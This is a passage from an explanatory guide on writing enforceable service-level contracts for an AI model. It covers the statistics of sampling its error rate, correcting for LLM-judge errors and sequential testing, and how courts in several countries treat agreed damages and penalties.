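If the assistant's true error rate is exactly 2%, a random monthly sample of 1,000 answers will contain 20 errors on average, and between 14 and 27 in nearly nine months out of ten. A contract that treats any result above 2% as a breach would therefore produce a false breach in 44% of months, charging a vendor that has kept its promise. A missed breach occurs when a vendor that broke its promise pays nothing.

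Raising the threshold reduces false breaches and increases missed ones. The table gives the chance that the vendor has to pay in a given month, assuming for now that reviewers grade every answer correctly.

| Answers sampled and breach threshold | True rate 1.5% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, breach at 21 errors | 8% | 44% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000, breach at 29 errors | 0.1% | 3.3% | 60% | 97% |
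| 3,000, breach at 75 errors | under 0.1% | 3.3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 200, breach at 8 errors | 1.1% | 4.9% | 25% | 55% |

A threshold of 29 errors in 1,000 carries a 3.3% risk of a false breach each month, which adds up to a 33% chance of at least one in a year. A vendor with a true error rate of 3% avoids a breach in 40% of months, but has only a 6% chance of avoiding one three months in a row.

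A sample of 200 is much less reliable. It misses a doubled error rate in 45% of months, even with a higher risk of a false breach. The insurer could combine five months of small samples to get the accuracy of a 1,000-answer sample, but this would delay the result. A sample of 3,000 detects a 3% rate reliably but requires 250 hours of reading a month.

### The same problem in factories

Manufacturers have dealt with this for decades through acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects some items from a delivery, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the most common plan, in which the buyer inspects *n* items and rejects the lot if more than *c* are defective. In the insurer's plan, *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 28.

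The parties to such a plan agree on two quality levels. The producer's risk is the chance of rejection at the acceptable level, here 2%, and the supplier wants it to be low. The consumer's risk is the chance of acceptance at a clearly unacceptable level, say 4%, and the buyer wants that to be low. NIST gives typical values of 1% to 20% for both. The insurer's plan has a producer's risk of 3.3% and a consumer's risk of 2.7%, so it is fairly strict by factory standards. Neither side has much protection between 2% and 4%.

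Factories can also save work by sampling in two stages. They accept a lot if the first sample is very good, reject it if the sample is very bad, and draw a second sample only when the first is inconclusive. The insurer could do the same. When a lot is rejected, factories usually inspect every item and replace the bad ones before anyone uses them, but the insurer cannot do this because policyholders have already read the answers.

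Developers of AI systems often skip these calculations. NIST warns in AI 800-3, its 2026 report on AI evaluation, that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

### Whether two reviewers find the same errors

Reviewers can disagree about which answers are errors even when their overall agreement is high. Suppose two people grade the same 1,000 answers and each marks 20 as errors, but only 10 of those are the same answers. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither marked, which is 98% of the total, but each accepted half of the answers that the other marked as errors.

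Cohen's kappa is a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 2% of answers as errors at random would agree 96.08% of the time. Kappa here is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The contract should require kappa, or the number of errors both reviewers found, to be reported alongside raw agreement. It also needs a rule for disagreements, such as a third reviewer whose decision is final.

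The rule for what counts as agreement with experts can greatly change the measured agreement rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews studies in which both a language model and experts graded medical text. In one study, the model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### Grading with a model and correcting its mistakes

A language model that grades another system's answers, called a judge, is much cheaper than a human reviewer. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest cut its labelling costs by more than a factor of ten, at comparable quality, by switching from human reviewers to a model.

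A judge's accuracy has two measures: sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes. To estimate them, people grade some of the same answers as the judge, and the parties treat the human grades as correct.

When errors are rare, a small loss of specificity matters more than a larger loss of sensitivity. In 1,000 answers with 20 real errors, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 catches 18 of the errors and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 acceptable answers. The measured error rate is then 2.8%, when the true rate is 2%. With the 29-error threshold, a vendor that exactly met its promised error rate would be in breach in 43% of months instead of 3.3%.

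Weaker tools do far worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for faulty citations in research papers. If 2% of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, reverses the distortion:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

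If the judge flags 29 answers in 1,000, the observed rate is 2.9%. The corrected rate is (0.029 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.019 / 0.89, which is about 2.1%, so the judge's errors account for most of the apparent breach. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI evaluations. Its formula is for the rate of correct answers, while the insurer counts errors, so anyone copying it has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

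The parties can instead leave the judge's score unchanged and adjust the threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the promised rate into the rate of flags that the judge would produce, so a 2% promise becomes a 2.78% flag rate. With an allowance for chance, a threshold of 38 flags in 1,000 brings false breaches back to 3.6% of months. This threshold catches a true 4% rate 89% of the time, compared with 97% for perfect grading, so the judge's mistakes still leave the insurer with less protection.

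### What the correction depends on

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of specificity. With the same 2.9% observed rate, a specificity of 0.98 would give a true rate of 1.0%, and a perfect specificity would give 3.2%. A one-percentage-point difference in the estimated specificity can therefore determine whether the vendor pays.

This limits how much a cheap judge can save. Suppose the judge grades all 50,000 answers, and people grade 1,000 of them to measure its accuracy. Using a formula from Lee and colleagues, the uncertainty is about 0.8 percentage points either way. If the insurer used only the 1,000 human grades, it would be about 0.9 points. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's accuracy, so having the judge grade more answers would barely help. Other methods combine human and machine grades more efficiently, but they also need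 human grades.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a judge. If 2% of answers are wrong, a judge that passes everything is 98% accurate but catches none of the wrong answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using the average of sensitivity and specificity instead in *Balanced Accuracy*. That average is 50% for the judge that passes everything and 94.5% for the insurer's judge.

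A judge's accuracy can also change when the system it grades changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the formula's denominator, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler also found a case in which using one model's calibration for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. If the insurer's vendor changes the underlying model, the judge's accuracy should be measured again before the next payment depends on it.

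Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't help if the judge flags no defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. The insurer's formula would give a meaningless −1.1% for an observed rate of zero.

The judge model had detected many such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the gate did not use its scores. Calibration should therefore cover the whole process, from the conversation to the figure on the monthly report. Problems that spanned several messages were the most likely to be missed, so the insurer's judge needs to read each conversation in full.

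Dobi and colleagues apply the correction formula once the judge's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the rate it reports. The insurer's judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than a third of the 2.9% it reports, so correction is clearly necessary. Dobi and colleagues also check sudden rises by grading the same items again and sending the most influential ones to experts. The insurer should have people check some unflagged answers as well, because rechecking only the flagged ones would favour the vendor, just as rechecking only the recorded failures favoured Serco.

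### A test that the insurer can check at any time

An insurer with a monthly threshold has to wait until the month ends, so it may want to test every week instead. But ordinary statistical tests exceed their stated false-alarm rate if the insurer tests repeatedly and stops at the first bad result. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of fair coin tosses and tested each one at five points. Each test had a nominal false-alarm risk of 5%, but 16.5% of the series gave at least one false alarm. Zhou and colleagues note that anyone who keeps testing forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

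A running likelihood-ratio test avoids this. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose the insurer starts with a balance of $1 in play money and bets 1/49 of its current balance on each answer being wrong, at odds of 49 to 1. Those odds are fair if the true error rate is 2%. Each error doubles the balance, and each correct answer multiplies it by 48/49, or about 0.98.

The same multipliers also measure the evidence for a 4% error rate over a 2% one. An error is twice as likely at 4%, and a correct answer is 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, times as likely. The amount of money therefore shows how much more likely the results so far are at 4% than at 2%.

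| Answers graded | Errors, worse assistant | Money | Errors, compliant assistant | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | $4.51 | 2 | $0.53 |
| 200 | 9 | $9.97 | 4 | $0.28 |
| 300 | 13 | $22.05 | 6 | $0.15 |

A breach occurs when the insurer's money reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of fair bets ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the insurer plays or when it checks the total. A compliant vendor therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false breach over the whole contract. Under the 29-error monthly threshold, a vendor with an error rate of exactly 2% would have a 70% chance of at least one false breach over three years. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) builds payment schemes on tests of this kind.

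Detecting a true error rate of 4% takes roughly 380 answers on average. The exact figure is slightly higher because the last error usually takes the money past $20. If reviewers grade 1,000 answers a month as they arrive, 380 answers take less than two weeks.

The test takes much longer to detect smaller breaches. A true error rate of 3% takes about 3,800 answers, or nearly four months. At rates between 2% and 2.9%, the money tends to shrink, so a vendor that slightly breaks its promise will usually go undetected. The insurer can instead bet on a 3% rate, multiplying the money by 1.5 for each error and by 0.99 for each correct answer. The test then needs about 1,350 answers to detect a 3% rate and about 470 to detect a 4% rate.

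A long good record also makes a later rise in errors slower to detect. After six months at exactly 2%, the insurer's dollar has typically shrunk to almost nothing. If the error rate then doubled, the dollar would take more than 5,000 further answers to reach $20. In a one-year contract, the insurer can solve this by splitting the dollar into twelve equal parts and starting a new series of bets with one part each month. The overall 5% limit still holds because the total stake is still $1. One month's part has to grow 240-fold to reach $20 alone, so a 4% error rate takes about 690 answers to detect, whenever it begins.

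If a judge does the grading, the multipliers must come from its flag rates. The judge above has a flag rate of 2.78% when the true rate is 2% and 4.56% when it is 4%, so a flag multiplies the money by 1.64 instead of 2. The 5% guarantee then holds only if the parties know the judge's accuracy, which they can only estimate.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Some failures, such as leaking a policyholder's medical details, should almost never happen, and reviewers may read 1,000 answers without finding one. By the rule of three, finding no failures in *n* cases shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 answers, that limit is about 0.3%.

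The 3 comes from solving for the failure rate *p* at which a sample of *n* cases has a 5% chance of containing no failures. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A clean sample of 1,000 answers therefore supports only a leak rate below 0.3%, which would still allow 150 leaks in a month of 50,000 answers. To support a promise of fewer than one leak in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 clean answers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, because its absence does not show that the drug never causes it.

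The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If a judge catches only half of them, a clean result from 1,000 answers supports an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate. For failures that a program can recognise reliably in the logs, such as a forbidden tool action, the insurer should search all 50,000 conversations rather than a sample.

### Who bears the doubt

Each threshold determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Most of the rules above protect the vendor, since the insurer has to show that the error rate is too high. Feng and colleagues instead assume that a system fails until the results show otherwise, because they want to avoid certifying an unsafe one. Under their test, the insurer's vendor would pass with a sample of 1,000 only if it had 12 errors or fewer.

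| Rule, with perfect grading | Who bears most of the doubt | Vendor at 1% pays | Vendor at exactly 2% pays | Vendor at 3% escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at 13 errors in 1,000 | vendor | 21% of months | 96% of months | almost never |
| Breach at 21 errors in 1,000 | shared | 0.1% of months | 44% of months | 3% of months |
| Breach at 29 errors in 1,000 | insurer | almost never | 3.3% of months | 40% of months |
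| Running test for 4% against 2% | insurer | almost never | at most 5% chance over the whole contract | for about four months on average |

The first rule makes sense before launch, when the insurer can wait for more evidence. It would be harsh as a test for monthly penalties, because a vendor with half the promised error rate would still have to pay in about one month in five.

The US government has used two of these approaches in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food aid programme run by the states. Reviewers check a few hundred cases a year to estimate how much money each state pays out wrongly. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that the older penalty applies only if the lower end of a state's margin of error exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years running. From October 2027,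 states will also have to pay up to 15% of benefit costs, and this share depends on the estimate alone.

The new rule sets each state's share by the band its estimated error rate falls in. The two middle bands are only two percentage points wide, but a typical margin of error spans more than four points. Using 2023 figures and the rules for the first two years, Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that California would have had a 52% chance of paying nothing and a 47.5% chance of paying the full 15%, a difference of more than $2 billion. They also found that a state's error rate in one year did little to predict its rate the next, so a state that improved its administration might not pay less.

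The insurer has less at stake, but it faces the same choice for each remedy. A false breach is tolerable if it costs the vendor only a modest credit, so 29 errors in a month could be enough to trigger the credit. Ending the contract is much more serious, so the insurer could reserve it for a vendor that fails the running test.

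## Setting a payment that a court will enforce

The insurer's vendor owes a payment when reviewers find 29 or more errors in a month's sample of 1,000 answers. The vendor may refuse to pay and argue that the agreed sum is a penalty in the legal sense, which a court will not enforce. If a court agreed, the insurer would usually have to prove its losses from the wrong answers, which the agreed sum was meant to make unnecessary.

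In the invented example, the insurer estimates before signing that each wrong answer costs it $40 on average. For a month in breach, the vendor pays:

(measured error rate − 2%) × 50,000 × $40

If the measured error rate is 2.9%, the system has made 450 more errors than the vendor's promised limit allows, so the vendor pays $18,000. At 4%, it has made 1,000 more, and the vendor pays $40,000.

The insurer could instead ask for a flat $500,000 for any breach. That would be simpler, but it is 28 times the estimated loss when 2.9% of the answers are wrong and 12.5 times when 4% are wrong. The flat sum would match the estimate only if 27% of the answers were wrong.

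The $40 might come from a calculation like this one, also invented:

| What follows from 1,000 wrong answers | Cases | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost to the insurer | 600 | $0 | $0 |
| A phone call to correct the mistake | 300 | $15 | $4,500 |
| A formal complaint | 90 | $150 | $13,500 |
| A payment to a policyholder who relied on the answer | 10 | $2,200 | $22,000 |
| All cases | 1,000 | $40 on average | $40,000 |

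Ten cases account for more than half of the total. With five such cases instead of ten, the average would be $29, and with twenty it would be $62. Courts do not expect an estimate to be exact, but the insurer should know which figures the estimate depends on.

The contract should also state that the sample's error rate counts as the rate for the month. Each error in the sample represents 50 answers, so it adds $2,000 to the payment. A vendor with a true rate of exactly 2% would sometimes have an unlucky sample, and would pay an average of about $700 a month for excess errors it did not make. Unless the vendor has accepted that risk in the contract, it can dispute the measurement every time it owes a payment.

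### Where the penalty rule came from

In the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court case *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)*, Neuberger and Sumption (2015) trace the rule against penalties to a form of bond common by the sixteenth century. A man who borrowed £50 might sign a bond for £100 that lapsed if he repaid the loan on time. If he was late, the lender could sue for the £100 without proving any loss. The Court of Chancery treated the bond only as security for the debt and stopped the lender from enforcing it if the borrower paid the lender's actual loss, interest and costs. Other courts adopted the practice after statutes of 1696 and 1705, and later applied a similar rule to sums that contracts fixed as damages.

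The usual justification for the rule against penalties is that contract law gives the injured party what it was promised, or its value, and does not punish the party that broke the promise. Worthington points out in *The Death of Penalties in Two Legal Cultures* that this applies even if both sides freely agreed to the sum.

Critics reply that businesses can look after themselves. Neuberger and Sumption had some sympathy with this view and doubted that judges would invent the rule today, but they kept it because almost all major Western legal systems have something similar, and because small businesses and professionals often have no other protection against such terms.

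### England

The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, set out the traditional English tests in Dunlop v New Garage in 1915. The tyre maker Dunlop had a contract under which a garage owed £5 for every tyre, cover or tube that it sold below the list price. Lord Dunedin offered four guidelines:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably be proved to follow from the breach.
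- A sum is a penalty if the breach is only a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the amount unpaid.
- A sum is presumed to be a penalty if it is the same for several kinds of event, some serious and some trifling.
- A sum is not a penalty merely because nobody could estimate the loss precisely in advance.

Dunlop won its case even though it lost nothing directly when a garage sold one tube a shilling too cheaply. It was concerned that undercutting would damage its whole network of dealers. Neuberger and Sumption noted that Dunlop's clause appeared to fail every guideline except the last, and thought later judges had treated the guidelines too much like a statute.

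Under the broader test that now applies, a sum is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the injured party has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. It rarely does in a simple damages clause, so Lord Dunedin's guidelines are usually still adequate for such clauses. A clause is not invalid merely because it is meant to influence the other side's conduct.

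The court decided two cases together under this test. Mr Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, he lost instalments of the price worth up to $44 million. The court upheld the term because the business was worth much less to the buyer without his loyalty. In the other case, Mr Beavis overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park by 56 minutes, and the operator, ParkingEye, charged him £85.

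Neither ParkingEye, the operator, nor the landowner had to show that the driver's parking had cost it £85. According to the official summary of the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015), the landowner had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for shoppers, and ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in earning income to run the scheme. The charge was also in line with practice elsewhere, and large notices had announced it.

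The insurer's formula should pass. A single wrong answer about flood cover could conceivably cost the insurer tens of thousands of dollars, so $40 is not extravagant, and the payment grows only with the number of errors. The insurer and the vendor probably also have lawyers, and when properly advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, there is a "strong initial presumption" that they are the best judges of what is legitimate.

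That presumption would also help to defend the flat $500,000, and the insurer could point to wider interests such as its reputation and its duties to its regulator. But it would have to explain why those interests justify the same payment for an error rate of 2.9% as for one of 20%. The sum is five months' fees, and a court would probably not enforce it without evidence that a slightly high error rate threatens interests worth that much.

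### The United States

Contract law in the United States varies by state, but most courts ask similar questions. Judges often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 356, an agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving loss. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty.

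Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) has a similar rule for sales of goods. Morrison & Foerster's *The Enforceability of Service Credits and Liquidated Damages under New York Law* adds a factor from that section, which is how inconvenient or impractical it would be to get an adequate remedy another way. An assistant that a vendor runs for the insurer is mainly a service, so the UCC might not apply directly, but a court could still borrow its reasoning.

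In Lake River v. Carborundum (1985), a federal appeals court applied Illinois law and refused to enforce a contract's formula for a shortfall payment. Carborundum, which made an abrasive powder, had promised to send Lake River at least 22,500 tons over three years for bagging, but sent 12,000. The formula required Carborundum to pay the full bagging price for the missing tons, about $241,000, even though Lake River had saved the cost of bagging them.

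Judge Richard Posner explained that a single sum for breaches of obviously different gravity is not a reasonable attempt to estimate damages. A court that followed this reasoning would probably refuse to enforce the flat $500,000. A sliding scale alone would not fix the problem, since Carborundum's payment rose with the number of missing tons and was still unenforceable. That scale followed the price, but the scale in a service level agreement has to follow the customer's loss.

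Posner followed the rule with open reluctance. He thought that a firm could make its promise more believable by agreeing to a large penalty, and that substantial companies did not need protection from their own bargains. A new AI vendor with no track record might want to win a customer's trust this way. This is a good argument for changing the law, but a vendor that later refuses to pay can still rely on the current law.

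New York's highest court applied the rule to two well-advised parties in 2020. D'Agostino, a supermarket chain behind on its rent, agreed to leave a building owned by Columbia University and pay the university about $262,000 in instalments. If it missed a payment and did not make it up after notice, it would owe all the remaining rent under the old lease. D'Agostino fell behind, and Columbia claimed just over $1 million when $175,751.73 of the instalments was unpaid.

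In *Trustees of Columbia Univ. in the City of N.Y. v D'Agostino Supermarkets*, Rivera (2020) held that the larger sum was a penalty. She pointed out that D'Agostino would have owed the same million if it had missed only the last instalment of about $16,000. The insurer's flat sum has the same defect, since the vendor would owe as much for 29 errors in the sample as for 200.

*Permissible Damages Following Breach of Commercial Tenant Agreements* (Russell and Mann, 2020) reports that the court split four to three. Chief Judge DiFiore dissented, arguing that a sophisticated company should accept the consequences of a settlement it had freely negotiated. All seven judges agreed that parties may fix damages in advance, so the close vote shows how hard it can be to predict whether a court will enforce a particular clause.

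The vendor would have to show that the insurer's sum is out of proportion to the loss the parties could foresee, which helps the insurer if its estimate is sound. In D'Agostino, the disproportion was easy to show because the unpaid amount was known to the cent.

### Australia, France and Germany

Australian courts apply the rule more widely than English ones. In Andrews v ANZ (2012), customers challenged bank charges for events such as a bounced cheque. The customers had not broken any promise, so in England the rule would not have applied. The High Court of Australia held that a payment could be a penalty without a breach if it was in substance security for some other obligation. Neuberger and Sumption refused to follow this decision because they feared that courts would start reviewing ordinary conditional payments.

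Four years later, in Paciocco v ANZ, the same Australian court upheld late-payment fees of $20 and $35 on credit cards. The customer's expert had put the bank's direct cost at a few dollars, but the majority accepted that the bank had wider interests, including its provisions for bad debts and the capital it had to hold. The insurer could make a similar argument about costs that do not arise from any single answer, such as extra supervision of a poorly performing assistant. It would need evidence of those costs, and $500,000 would still be hard to justify at 2.9%.

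French law allows penalties but gives judges power over the amount. Since 2016 the rule has been in article 1231-5 of the Civil Code. A judge can reduce a sum that is manifestly excessive or increase one that is derisory, even if neither party asks, and the parties cannot exclude this power. The flat $500,000 would therefore be valid in France, but a judge could reduce it, and might increase a penalty of $1 per error.

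German courts can also reduce a disproportionate penalty at the debtor's request, under section 343 of the Civil Code. But section 348 of the Commercial Code removes this protection from a merchant that promised the penalty in the course of its business, as the insurer's vendor would. If the two companies had negotiated the $500,000 individually, the vendor might have to pay it in full. If the sum came from one side's standard terms, a court could strike it out as unreasonable and would not replace it with a smaller one.

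Even German merchants have some protection in extreme cases. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a company that had promised to pay 15,000 marks per violation. It had sold 7,000 children's heat cushions, so the total came to about €53.7 million. The court held that good faith required a reduction because the sum was so far out of proportion to the wrong.

A payment per error can grow in the same way, because one faulty document can produce thousands of identical wrong answers. If all 50,000 answers in a month were wrong, the insurer's formula would give a payment of $1.96 million. A monthly cap protects the vendor and also makes the total easier to defend in court.

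| Law | $40 per excess error | Flat $500,000 for any breach | If the court objects to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | likely to stand | probably fails, but the insurer could argue for wider interests | the sum is unenforceable, and the insurer has to prove its loss |
| New York and similar US states | likely to stand | very likely to fail | the same |
| Australia | likely to stand | probably fails, even if it does not depend on a breach | enforceable only up to the insurer's loss |
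| France | likely to stand | valid | the judge sets a lower amount |
| Germany | likely to stand if negotiated | may stand if negotiated; likely to fail in standard terms | reduced in extreme cases if negotiated; void in standard terms |

The ratings are judgements about an invented contract, and a court would look at all of its terms. A customer that expects to enforce the promise in more than one country should still choose the formula, because the table shows a reason to risk the flat sum only in Germany.

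### Whether a service credit is a price reduction

A vendor and a customer can try to avoid the English penalty rule by describing the service credit as a change in the price. The rule covers only what a party owes for breaking its promise, so the courts do not review the price. Neuberger and Sumption mentioned "variable payments dependent on the standard or speed of performance" among the ordinary terms they wanted to keep outside the rule. They also accepted that a supplier could be required to earn part of its fee by performing well.

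But a court can still treat a payment labelled a price adjustment as a penalty if it is a "disguised punishment" for breach. The insurer pays $2 an answer, so the 450 excess errors in a month with a 2.9% error rate cost it $900 in fees. A $900 credit is plainly a lower price for fewer good answers, but an $18,000 credit, twenty times as much, makes better sense as compensation for the harm that the wrong answers caused.

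The insurer could argue that an unreliable assistant makes the whole service less valuable, including the correct answers, because nobody can tell which answers to trust. This resembles the argument about Mr Makdessi's loyalty, and it might justify a credit of $18,000 on a bill of $100,000. It could not justify treating $500,000 as a price reduction, because the vendor would be supplying the service that month and also paying the insurer $400,000.

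A stricter version of this approach could lower the fee when the error rate exceeds 2%, without imposing any duty to keep the rate at or below 2%. The English rule would then not apply, because there would be no breach. But the insurer could not claim damages for a high error rate or end the contract for breach because of one, and an Australian court might still examine the payment. Giving up those rights is not worthwhile when the $40 formula can probably pass the test as damages.

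New York law complicates the advice to let a customer claim more than its service credit. According to Morrison & Foerster, New York courts have refused to enforce clauses that let the injured party choose between the agreed sum and its actual loss. The courts reasoned that the parties had not really fixed the damages if one of them could ask for more. The decisions the firm cites on this point date from 1960 to 1984, and several come from lower courts, but a vendor could still rely on them.

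Under New York law, therefore, the insurer should make the formula its only claim to money for a high monthly error rate and expressly keep its right to terminate. The contract can leave other breaches, such as a leak of personal data, to ordinary damages. English law gives the insurer more freedom to keep both the formula payment and a claim for damages for the error rate, as long as it does not recover the same loss twice.

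The legal systems may also differ on credits that rise with repeated failures. SCL's example is a credit of £20 on the first day of a breach, £30 on the second and £40 on the third. Lawyers used to find rising credits hard to defend, because the same failure cannot be worth three different amounts if the credit is only an estimate of loss. SCL thinks English courts are now more likely to accept them, since a customer has a legitimate interest in avoiding repeated failures.

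If the insurer wanted $60 per error from the third bad month in a row, it should be able to explain what has changed by then to justify that sum. For example, policyholders may have started to ring the call centre to check every answer. In the United States, where the sum has to be reasonable in light of the loss, the insurer would need figures to show this.

### The £84,450 chocolate mousse

A small payment can become enormous if the rules for repeating it are badly drafted. In 2008 the catering company Medirest, part of Compass, began a seven-year contract to feed patients at two hospitals run by Mid Essex, a public health trust. The trust paid about £178,000 a month. It could deduct £5, £15 or £30 for each failure, depending on severity, and deduct the same amount again at the end of each repair period until Medirest showed that it had fixed the problem.

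The parties disagreed from the start about how to calculate deductions. For July 2008, Medirest calculated £75 and the trust calculated £3,570. By January 2009 the trust was claiming £587,000 for six months, more than half of Medirest's fee for that period. Cranston (2012) lists the items behind the claim in *Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd (t/a Medirest) v Mid Essex Hospital*.

| Fault found in August 2008 | Deduction in the trust's March 2009 figures | Deduction after the trust's September 2009 review |
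|---|---|---|
| Mousse one day out of date | £84,450 | £30 |
| Box of out-of-date ketchup sachets | £46,320 | £30 |
| Refrigerator with no temperature on its display | £94,830 | £180 |
| Out-of-date bagels | £96,060 | £12,990 |

Staff had thrown the mousse away as soon as the trust's inspectors found it. Even at £30, the highest rate, a total of £84,450 would require about 2,800 repeated deductions. In several such cases the trust kept counting because it never received an email confirming a repair, although its own senior staff had been there when Medirest fixed the problem. The trust claimed £716,000 in total before the review reduced the figure to about £192,000.

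The first judge, Cranston, called important parts of the calculation absurd. He held that the trust had broken a duty to cooperate in good faith and had used its power to make deductions irrationally. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2013. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Mid-Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd*, the court held that the trust could not be criticised for deducting everything the contract allowed. Deducting more broke the terms on deductions themselves, and the trust had repaid the excess.

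The dispute was about good faith and the wording of the contract, so the case does not settle when a repeated deduction becomes a penalty. SCL thinks these deductions "sound unconscionable and extravagant by any measure". But a vendor should not count on a general duty of fairness to protect it from a harsh calculation. It needs exact rules on when the counting stops, what proof of repair is enough, and the most it can owe in a month. Mid Essex's contract did have a cap, but it was the whole monthly fee.

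The insurer's clause avoids the worst of this problem because each wrong answer counts once, however long it goes uncorrected. The contract should also set out how to resolve disagreements about the count. The vendor could immediately pay the part it accepts and refer the rest to an independent expert, who would have a deadline. In August 2009 Medirest offered £150,000 to settle, which Cranston called realistic, but the trust rejected the offer and the contract ended that October.

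### Payments owed when the contract ends

A customer may end the contract partway through a period of poor service. In Triple Point v PTT, the supplier of a software system missed its deadlines, and the customer ended the contract before most of the work was finished. The contract provided a daily sum for delay until the customer accepted the work, according to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Triple Point Technology, Inc (Respondent) v PTT Public Company Ltd (Appellant)* (2021). The Court of Appeal had limited the customer to about $155,000, the sum for delay to the work it had eventually accepted.

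The Supreme Court restored an award of about $3.5 million. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Revisits Liquidated Damages Clauses in Triple Point v PTT* (2021) explains that the customer keeps the agreed sums that built up before termination and can claim ordinary damages for what happens afterwards, unless the contract clearly provides otherwise. Fenwick Elliott's *Triple Point, Inc v PTT Public Company Ltd* quotes Lady Arden, who said the parties must be taken to know that these sums stop building up at termination.

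If the insurer ended its contract on 15 November after measured error rates of 4% in September and October, the vendor would still owe $80,000 for those two months. The contract should also state how to treat the first half of November, for example by applying the formula to the answers given up to that date and reducing the sample in proportion. After that, the insurer could claim ordinary damages for losses that the termination caused, such as the extra cost of a replacement.

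In the same case, the Supreme Court held that the agreed sums for delay counted towards the general cap on the supplier's liability. Simmons & Simmons' *Liquidated damages and limitations of liability* (2021) reports that the judges also decided, by three to two, that the cap's exception for negligence covered a supplier that had broken a contractual duty to use reasonable care, so the cap did not limit damages for breaking that duty.

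Suppose the insurer's contract limits the vendor's total liability to $300,000 a year. Six months at 4% would use up $240,000, leaving $60,000 for all other claims that year. If the assistant then leaked policyholders' medical details, the insurer could recover no more than that. The insurer can avoid this by putting a separate cap on the monthly payments. It should also define any exception for negligence, because the errors that the formula covers may themselves result from negligence, such as careless testing by the vendor.

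### Records of the estimate

English courts judge a sum by the circumstances at the time of the agreement, so calculations the insurer makes after a dispute begins carry much less weight. US courts may also consider the actual loss. The insurer should therefore keep records from both before signing and during the contract.

Before signing, it should keep:

- the call-centre, complaint and compensation figures behind the $40, with their dates and sources
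- the calculation itself, including the lower and higher estimates
- a list of the losses that the sum covers and those that it leaves out, so that nobody claims them twice
- the vendor's comments on the estimate and any changes that the parties made in response
- the reasons for any amount above the direct cost, such as extra supervision

During the contract, the customer should record what happens after each wrong answer that reviewers find. If 20 in every 1,000 lead to a payment, rather than the expected 10, the parties can revise the figure when they renew. They should not change it for past months, because both sides accepted the risk that the agreed sum would be too high or too low.

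A contract clause calling the sum "a genuine pre-estimate of loss" is useful but cannot replace these records, because courts look at the substance of the payment, whatever label both sides agreed to. Neuberger and Sumption add that the result cannot depend on evidence of what the parties privately intended, though the commercial background does count. A careless email calling the payment a punishment would therefore not automatically invalidate the $40, nor would a polite email make the $500,000 enforceable.

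### Whether losses that are hard to prove help the customer

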